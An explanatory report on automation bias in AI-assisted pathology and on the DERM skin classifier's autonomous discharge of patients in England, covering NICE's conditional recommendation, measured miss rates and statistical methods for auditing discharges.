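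In one of the two misses in the middle row, the pathologist overlooked a tumour that the program had outlined. The program also outlined about ten harmless areas per slide, such as blood vessels and nerves. Pathologists dismissed these easily, but dismissing so many may make them more likely to dismiss a real tumour.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to count the diagnoses that readers changed from right to wrong separately from those they changed from wrong to right. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) includes a study of whether cancers had started in the lung or spread there, and it splits both counts by which type was mistaken for the other.

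In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a classifier, at least two weeks apart. Sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with the classifier, so misses fell from about 54 to 35 in 312 readings. But in five readings, a pathologist who had found the cancer unaided missed it when the classifier missed it too. The screen had marked all of these wrong classifier answers as low-confidence. The less experienced pathologists still followed some of them, even when the classifier called an invasive cancer normal tissue or a mild abnormality.

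Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the share of tumour cells in a picture. Some genetic tests require at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true share. Advice from an AI program brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but it made more correct estimates wrong than wrong estimates correct.

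| Readings | Wrong changed to right | Right changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate, 2,736 of cancerous slides | 213 | 12 |
| Paige Prostate, 5,696 of benign slides | 156 | 96 |
| Galen Second Read, 1,187 of cancerous slides | 41 | 0 |
| Galen Second Read, 1,127 of benign slides | 0 | 36 |
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, 312 of larynx cancers | at least 24 | at least 5 |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 560 estimates | 29 | 38 |

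The zeros for Galen are there because it is designed not to show pathologists its result for a slide they have called cancerous. In the last two rows, the readings were weeks apart, and some answers would have changed without any advice. Many did when pathologists reread skin biopsies in a study by Elmore and colleagues.

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by setting a ten-second limit on half the pictures. The number of correct estimates that turned wrong was the same with and without the limit, at 19 of 280. But under time pressure those wrong estimates were off by 28 percentage points instead of 19, and participants relied more on the program overall. A further analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that participants gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and that experienced participants relied on it less.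 A countdown only roughly reproduces the pressure in a busy laboratory, which comes from the number of slides still to read.

Wrong advice seems to do the most harm on difficult cases. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a 2020 study of liver cancer slides, pathologists were right on 76% of the hardest cases unaided. With the program's help, they were right on 95% of those where the program was right and only 31% of those where it was wrong. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because the cases the program misclassified were probably harder for people too. The same caution applies to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of 120 readings where the model was wrong.

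Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving deliberately wrong advice, because they then choose which cases get it. The clearest figures come from an experiment on breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to win their trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A clinic would soon stop using a system that was wrong 30% of the time, but the experiment shows that wrong suggestions from a trusted system can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy.

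In a 2020 experiment on skin lesions, Tschandl and colleagues found that good advice from a classifier helped the least experienced readers most. Deliberately faulty advice misled readers at every level of experience, including experts.

Clinicians' willingness to overrule a program can also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used a program to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the program was usually right or stopped checking so carefully, and the rate of agreement doesn't show which. A hospital could find out by having clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the program's on a random sample of cases every month.

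### Who reads first, and what the screen shows

**The clinician reads first and the classifier second.** This protects the clinician's judgment and records both answers, so the hospital can count how often clinicians correct a wrong diagnosis or abandon a right one after seeing the classifier's answer. But it takes longer. One of the three English hospitals gave up on it after 11 cases because of the data entry and compulsory second opinions. A hospital using the classifier routinely could drop much of that paperwork.

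Reading first doesn't guarantee an independent opinion either. In the English study, the pathologist whose report was changed from benign to low-grade cancer had noticed the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain. Because the program would check the slide afterwards, the pathologist read it less carefully and left the spot for the program to confirm.

**The clinician sees the classifier's answer from the start.** The savings in time and stains come from this design. It is also the design most prone to automation bias, because the clinician never forms an opinion without the classifier's advice. It makes most sense when another check follows, as in Utrecht, where every node that looked clear still got the special stain.

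**The screen shows a coarse label instead of a named diagnosis.** A program can show the label "suspicious" and point to a spot, as Paige Prostate does, and leave the diagnosis to the pathologist. The clinician then has to look for a reason to agree and can't just copy a wrong grade or tumour type. But a named diagnosis can be easier to check. A dermatologist who sees "basal cell carcinoma" on the screen can look for its typical blood vessels. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, readers had to name the diagnosis. Probabilities for each of seven diagnoses helped them, but a single probability of malignancy didn't. A coarse label may still be enough for deciding whether to do a biopsy. However, a wrong "not suspicious" can reassure a clinician just as a wrong diagnosis of a mole can.

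Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making low-confidence answers harder to ignore, for instance with a pop-up. Their pathologists could already see the warning, so hiding those answers until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis might work better.

**The classifier checks only the cases that the clinician has cleared.** It then can't persuade anyone to drop a cancer they have found, so h in the formula is zero unless the clinician reads less carefully because of the check. The clinician rereads only the flagged cases. The drawback is that this design can add false alarms but never remove them, so it suits slides, where a stain can often settle the doubt, better than a skin clinic that is already short of appointments. (In the reverse arrangement, a clinician reviews the lesions that the classifier wants to discharge.)

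For a hospital mainly worried about missed cancers, checking cleared cases looks like the safest place to start. If it also wants to save time or use fewer stains, it could show the classifier's answer earlier, but only after measuring how often its own clinicians abandon a correct diagnosis.

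## Letting a classifier discharge patients and finding what it misses

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a skin classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics, can already discharge patients in England without a clinician looking at their pictures. Its sensitivity in most studies is about 94% to 98%, close to that of dermatologists. But hospitals have learned about the cancers it misses mainly from dermatologists who check its discharges, and autonomous use removes those checks.

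### How DERM decides who goes home

Trained staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. DERM then gives it one of seven labels: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, intra-epidermal carcinoma (Bowen's disease), actinic keratosis, atypical mole or benign (NICE, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns the most serious. A patient whose lesion is labelled benign can leave the urgent pathway with a letter, while an NHS dermatologist reviews lesions labelled as cancer or pre-cancer. The algorithm doesn't update itself. Each assessment costs £30.

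Many lesions never reach DERM. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, list the exclusions:

- patients under 18, and patients with four or more lesions
- lesions wider than 2.3 cm, ulcerated lesions and lesions that a doctor has already biopsied
- lesions on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes
- lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars

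About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway fail these tests, according to company data in NICE's *Committee discussion*. The exclusions remove some of the cases classifiers handle worst, such as the melanomas on palms and soles that PanDerm tended to miss. DERM's published sensitivity therefore applies only to the other three-quarters.

### What the certificate covers

DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European certificate for the highest-risk medical devices. The class reflects how much harm a wrong answer could do, not how accurate the device is, and it determines how closely an outside body must examine the maker's evidence. After certification, that body keeps reviewing the maker's safety reports.

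Since February 2024, NHS England has required either this certificate or the British UKCA Class IIa mark for autonomous diagnosis, according to *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which Edge Health wrote for NHS England. DERM was then the only skin classifier that qualified. Moleanalyzer pro had a lower European class and was intended only to help professionals recognise melanoma. The phone app SkinVision had only a Class I mark and was not approved for autonomous use.

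A certificate applies to a particular product and use. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, which makes assessments autonomously using a standard smartphone. A hospital can't assume that a miss rate measured with dermoscopic pictures will hold for DERM Zero.

### NICE's conditional recommendation

NICE's committee first proposed using DERM only in research. Objectors then took the draft to a resolution panel, which hears complaints that NICE broke its own procedures. The panel decided that the committee hadn't followed the framework for early assessments, and that following it would have led to a recommendation for use. This ruling changed the outcome, but the committee's doubts about the evidence stayed in the guidance.

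Hospitals can use DERM for three years from May 2025 while the company arranges further studies. NICE's *Recommendations* require a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin, and require regular monitoring of DERM's performance. Hospitals should add other protections "when necessary", which can include professional review of every patient's results.

Darker skin is subject to review because there is little evidence for it. In one of the two main studies that NICE considered, nobody had black skin, and in the other 1% did. Company data showed no missed cancers in people with Fitzpatrick types V and VI, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. The review adds little work. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that it affects 2% to 4% of patients, and the company's software sends them to a clinician automatically.

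NICE updated its research requirements in March 2026 but did not change its recommendation. In the original version of its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE called a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists reading photographs "essential" for a later positive decision. It now lists that comparison as evidence that would support a positive decision but is not essential. The essential items are DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy in people with skin types V and VI. NICE also wants separate data for autonomous use and for use with a professional review.

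The plan describes the existing comparison as "good indirect evidence". That seems generous, because the main safety question is whether DERM misses more cancers than the people it replaces, and the studies so far were too small to answer it.

### How accurate DERM is

| Evidence before NICE | DERM's sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM's specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
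| Company data from NHS services | 97% (melanoma 95%) | – | – | – |
| Thomas and colleagues, two hospital trusts | 96–100% | – | 70–73% | – |
| DERM-005, against dermatologists reading photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| DERM-003, against dermatologists seeing patients | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The company data covered 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist decided whether a lesion without a biopsy counted as benign.

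Differences between software versions probably explain part of the spread in specificity. The abstract of the study by Thomas and colleagues, reproduced by Stanford Health Care, gives 41% to 49% for one version and 70% to 73% for another. A hospital should ask which version produced any figure it is shown.

Neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 included a *test of equivalence*, which sets a margin in advance, for example two percentage points, and checks whether the data rule out a larger difference. NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and concluded that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. But confidence intervals from small studies nearly always overlap. The DERM-005 results are consistent with a total of 67 cancers, of which DERM found 63 and the dermatologists 65. If these are treated as two separate samples, the results are compatible with DERM's sensitivity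 being anywhere from about ten points lower than the dermatologists' to four points higher. Ruling out a shortfall of more than two points would take nearly 2,000 cancers in each group.

Southampton Clinical Trials Unit is planning a study of that size, *REAL-DERM*, which will compare at least 100,000 patients on DERM pathways with at least 100,000 on pathways without AI, at up to 16 hospital trusts. If 6% have cancer, each group will contain about 6,000 cancers. Researchers from the NHS and universities will analyse the results, and the company will have no say in the interpretation. The study was still being set up when its page was last updated, so hospitals are expanding autonomous use before they have its results.

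### Four cancers in Greater Manchester

Earnshaw and colleagues followed DERM's first three months at Northern Care Alliance, a hospital trust in Greater Manchester, starting in November 2024. DERM received pictures of 1,230 lesions. A dermatologist checked every planned discharge, so the study shows what would have happened without that check.

Of the 1,230 lesions, 711 went straight to an appointment with a dermatologist. DERM couldn't analyse the pictures of another 208, and a dermatologist reviewed those. DERM assessed the remaining 311 and a dermatologist then checked them. These appear to be the lesions it planned to discharge. The dermatologists agreed to discharge 231 and called in 80. Doctors biopsied 35 of the 80 and found four cancers that DERM had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

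Four in 311 is 1.3%, more than twice the 0.5% that the company's figures imply. The difference could be chance, since a true rate of 0.5% would produce four or more about 7% of the time. The 1.3% could also be an underestimate, because nobody biopsied the 231 lesions that both DERM and the dermatologist considered harmless.

Among the 353 lesions with a biopsy result and a usable DERM label, sensitivity was 95.3% and specificity 21%. These rates are consistent with DERM missing seven of 148 cancers and clearing 43 of 205 benign lesions. The seven missed cancers appear to be the four planned discharges plus three that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis (an invasive melanoma and two basal cell carcinomas). Those three patients saw a dermatologist, but if the trust had sent everyone with that label to a routine list, the patient with melanoma could have waited months, which is the danger described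 earlier of grouping melanoma with actinic keratosis.

The dermatologists' first-choice diagnosis had a sensitivity of 88.5% on the same lesions, lower than DERM's. But they had arranged a biopsy for every lesion, so their wrong first choices didn't lead to anyone with cancer being discharged. They also named the exact diagnosis in 61.6% of cases, compared with 28.6% for DERM. Some of that gap arises because DERM tends to choose the more serious label. Earnshaw and colleagues suggest showing clinicians only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign" to limit automation bias.

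### Why 85% and 99.5% can both be right

Earnshaw and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 85%. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, report 99.5% in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*. At first sight, the first figure means that 15 in 100 cleared lesions are cancers, and the second that 1 in 200 is.

The Manchester figure covers only lesions that a doctor later biopsied. Most harmless lesions that DERM clears never get a biopsy, so the calculation excludes them but still includes the cancers. The company's figure also includes lesions without a biopsy and accepts a dermatologist's opinion that they are benign.

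The company's own data show how much this matters. DERM cleared 87.1% of lesions that dermatologists considered benign by eye, but only 23.7% of benign lesions that needed a biopsy. Here is an invented group of 10,000 lesions with roughly those rates:

| | Number | DERM clears |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 1,000 | 20 |
| Benign, biopsied | 1,000 | 237 |
| Benign, not biopsied | 8,000 | 6,968 |

The same DERM answers give a negative predictive value of 92% (237 of 257) among biopsied lesions and 99.7% (7,205 of 7,225) among all lesions.

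With the Manchester mix of 148 cancers and 205 benign lesions, the company's rates would give about 94%. Most of the gap between 99.5% and 85% therefore comes from which patients are counted. The rest comes from the seven misses, compared with the three expected from the company's rates.

The company's figure is the relevant one for a patient whom DERM discharges, but verification bias may inflate it. McLauchlan and colleagues had a dermatologist review every lesion, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. They had no confirmed outcome for 22.5% of the lesions DERM assessed. Among lesions with an outcome, about 11% were cancers, so classifying every lesion as non-cancerous would have had a negative predictive value of about 89%.

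### Is a second reader worth the money?

NICE's assessors expect a professional's review to raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would catch three of every five cancers that DERM misses. Review also undoes correct discharges. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of them.

Skin Analytics calculates that, for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals, dropping the second reader would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. At the company's price of £17 per review, that pays for about 3,500 reviews, so the 900 appointments are about a quarter of the planned discharges, the same share that the Manchester dermatologists called in.

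The number of cancers found in return depends on how many DERM misses:

| | 0.5% of planned discharges have cancer, reviewers catch three in five | Reviewers find cancer as often as in Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | about 10 | about 45 |
| Appointments per extra cancer | about 90 | about 20 |
| Review fees per extra cancer | about £6,000 | about £1,300 |

If an appointment costs £200, as in the earlier example, the fees add the equivalent of 30 appointments per cancer in the first case and about seven in the second. The totals are then roughly 120 and 27. A clinic that accepts 20 to 100 false alarms per missed cancer would drop the reviewer in the first case and could well keep one in the second. (Three of the four Manchester cancers were basal cell carcinomas, for which a lower ratio would be reasonable.)

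The hospital therefore needs to know its own miss rate before it can decide whether to stop looking for misses. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that new sites consider starting with a second reader and move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". A measured miss rate would be a safer basis for that move. By the calculation in the section on withholding predictions, if a hospital finds no cancer in 598 planned discharges, it can be 95% sure that fewer than one in 200 such patients has cancer.

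### Eighteen more hospital trusts

In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England, a region of 9 million people, would start using DERM that autumn in a three-year programme (Stanciuc, 2026, *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*). Another 25 English trusts already use DERM in some form.

The company expects early discharge for up to a third of urgent referrals, although its press release also gives a figure of 40%. Manchester's results support a lower estimate. The 311 planned discharges there were 25% of the lesions that DERM received, so if a quarter of urgent referrals are ineligible for DERM, it could discharge only about 19% of all urgent referrals.

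The company estimates that the South East would save 27,000 appointments a year. If each saved appointment is one person sent home, a miss rate of 0.5% would leave about 135 of them with an undiagnosed skin cancer, and the Manchester rate would leave about 350. The company's negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma alone implies about 27 missed melanomas.

#### The case for it

The alternative to DERM is often a long wait. In 2023/24, 120,000 of more than 650,000 people on the urgent skin pathway waited more than 28 days for an answer. Skin Analytics commented in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that about one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found outside the urgent skin cancer pathway. A dermatologist who spends less time on harmless urgent referrals could see those patients sooner.

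In the same document, NHS England argued that only autonomous use can do this, because reading photographs takes up the same dermatologists' time. One clinician described a well-run photograph service that still couldn't keep up, with more than 4,000 people on its routine list.

Dermatologists miss cancers too, so the fair comparison for DERM is with them. Edge Health pooled published studies and found that when dermatologists who had seen the patient ruled out melanoma, they were right 98.9% of the time. When DERM ruled it out, in patients among whom melanoma was about as common, it was right 99.8% of the time. The patients and testing methods differed, so the gap doesn't prove that DERM is better, but these figures don't suggest that it is much worse.

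#### The case against it

Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be premature to abolish human review, since it still finds cancers in patients DERM would have discharged, although they accept that it finds few. Their study covers a single trust and didn't examine costs, so it is stronger evidence for keeping the review until a hospital has measured its own misses than for keeping it permanently.

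The British Association of Dermatologists says on its public website, Skin Health Info, that diagnostic AI could improve care but should be introduced without adding to existing pressures or inequalities. Dermatologists who advised NICE worried that DERM might only shift work within the hospital. It can classify a lesion as non-cancerous, but it recognises only a few benign conditions and doesn't treat any, so many discharged patients could join the routine list for a diagnosis. DERM also examines only the photographed lesion, whereas a dermatologist who sees the patient may notice a melanoma elsewhere.

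Patients like the speed but tend to want a person involved. University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, especially GPs. Participants also preferred a tool that a professional uses in a GP surgery to one that patients use alone at home. The survey didn't cover autonomous discharge from a hospital pathway, where a GP has already seen the lesion, so it is only indirect evidence against DERM. NHS England recommends asking for each patient's consent before DERM analyses the pictures.

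Autonomous use seems defensible in a hospital that first measures the classifier's misses with a second reader and then keeps measuring them. The timing is more of a concern, because NICE's three years end in 2028, before the South East programme does. By then, the trusts may have built their clinics around a system that NICE could still decline to recommend.

### Finding the cancers that went home

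Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) explains that the company's sensitivity figures came from cases in which a dermatologist overturned a planned discharge. Without that dermatologist, a missed cancer looks like a correct discharge until another doctor diagnoses it. If DERM stopped detecting cancers among the lesions it is least confident about clearing, the only change the clinic would notice is that queues were shorter.

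#### Reading a random sample

A hospital can have a dermatologist review a random sample of the cases the classifier discharged. The sample must be random because a dermatologist who checks only low-confidence cases won't see the cancers that the classifier confidently called benign.

Suppose the usual miss rate among discharges is 0.5% and the hospital wants to notice if it doubles to 1%. It needs a sample large enough to tell the two apart, and a limit on how many cancers it will accept in that sample. About 1,800 discharges with a limit of 14 cancers will do:

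| True miss rate | Cancers expected in 1,800 discharges | Chance of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 4% |
| 1% | 18 | 79% |

The hospital would raise a false alarm about its classifier one time in 25 and catch a real doubling about four times in five. Catching a doubling nine times in ten would take about 2,500 discharges. For a larger failure, such as a rise in the rate to 2%, a sample of about 340 with a limit of four cancers would be enough to catch it four times in five.

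These numbers assume that the audit finds every cancer in the sample. If the reader recognises only three in five from the photographs, as NICE's assessors' estimate implies, the expected counts shrink and the sample has to grow:

| Doubling to detect | Audit finds every miss | Audit finds three in five |
|---|---|---|
| All skin cancers, 0.5% to 1% | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Melanoma alone, 0.1% to 0.2% | 9,000 | 15,000 |

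With 27,000 discharges a year across 18 trusts, an average trust would have 1,500 and would need two years to reach 3,000, even if it read every one. The region could reach 3,000 in under seven months by reading one discharge in five, for about £51,000 at the company's price. The trusts should therefore run a single audit together and use each trust's own figures only to look for very large failures.

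Because a reader and DERM will tend to miss the same cancers, the hospital could also invite some of the sampled patients back for a new picture after six months.

#### Linking discharges to the cancer registry

England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service records cancer diagnoses, and NICE names it as a possible source of data on DERM. A hospital could match every discharged patient against the registry and count cancers diagnosed at the same place on the body within, say, a year. This method doesn't depend on anyone recognising the cancer in the first photograph. It is also the only practical way to follow melanoma, which is too rare among discharged patients to study by sampling.

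This count is slow, and a later cancer isn't always a missed one, because some patients develop a new melanoma beside the old mole. The hospital should therefore make the same count for patients whom dermatologists discharged, matched for age and type of lesion. If 10 in 10,000 patients discharged by DERM and 9 in 10,000 discharged by dermatologists turn out to have melanoma within a year, there is little reason to think DERM misses more melanomas than dermatologists do.

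#### Advice to return

The discharge letter tells patients to keep watching the lesion and to seek advice if it keeps changing or worries them. This can shorten the delay after a miss, but only if the patient notices the change and the GP refers them again despite the hospital's benign result. A returning patient should see a dermatologist rather than be reassessed by DERM, which might well give the same result. The clinic should record each return and its outcome. A low number of returns doesn't prove that there were few misses, because reassured patients may stop checking the lesion.

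#### Rules for stopping

NICE asks the company to report new safety concerns, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if the evidence is late or unlikely to answer the open questions. A hospital also needs to agree on its own rule for when to bring back the second reader, and to do so before the first autonomous discharge.

Looking at an audit every month and stopping at the first bad result would cause many false alarms. A *sequential test* avoids this by keeping a running score. Each audited discharge changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at a miss rate of 1% than at 0.5%:

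$$\text{cancer: } \ln\frac{0.010}{0.005} \approx +0.69 \qquad \text{no cancer: } \ln\frac{0.990}{0.995} \approx -0.005$$

To keep roughly the same error rates as before, the hospital brings back the second reader if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or about 2.8. If the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or about −1.6, the rate looks acceptable and the hospital resets the score to zero. The test needs about 900 to 1,000 discharges on average instead of 1,800.

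The four cancers among 311 planned discharges in Manchester would give a score of about 1.2. That is neither low enough to be reassuring nor high enough to justify stopping, so the trust should keep reading cases.

Some events need a response before the score is available. A missed invasive melanoma calls for an immediate review of the case, including whether the lesion was eligible and the picture was sharp. A sudden change in the share of patients discharged suggests that the camera, the patients or the software has changed. A new version of DERM should start with a second reader, as at a new site.

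### Benign slides without a pathologist

No tissue-slide software appears to be authorised in the United States or Europe to report a slide as benign without a pathologist. The FDA allows Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read only as aids to a pathologist, who must still read the slides. A manufacturer would need a new authorisation, with evidence for that use, to remove the pathologist. The European Union normally regulates slide software that helps diagnose cancer under its rules for laboratory tests, in the second-highest of four risk classes, and an independent body must assess it.

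American rules for skin devices also assume that a doctor decides. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* moved melanoma detectors from its highest risk class to the middle one. It also gave them a new name that limits them to "adjunctive" use by physicians trained in skin cancer. A system that discharges patients on its own, as DERM does, wouldn't fit that description.

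Cervical screening set a precedent for leaving slides unread in 1998, when the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that could set aside up to a quarter of smears with no human review. A smear contains loose cells, usually from a woman who has no symptoms and will be screened again in a few years. But a prostate or breast biopsy follows a suspicious finding. Cancer is far more common in these biopsies, and a benign report may end the investigation.

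Suppose 400 of 1,000 prostate biopsy slides contain cancer, and a program has 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity, about what the best PANDA entries achieved at new hospitals. It would clear 488 slides, of which eight (1.6%) would contain cancer. That is three times the company's rate for DERM's discharges, even though the program is as sensitive as DERM. The laboratory's savings would also be limited, because it would still need pathologists to read the other 512 slides and audit the cleared ones.
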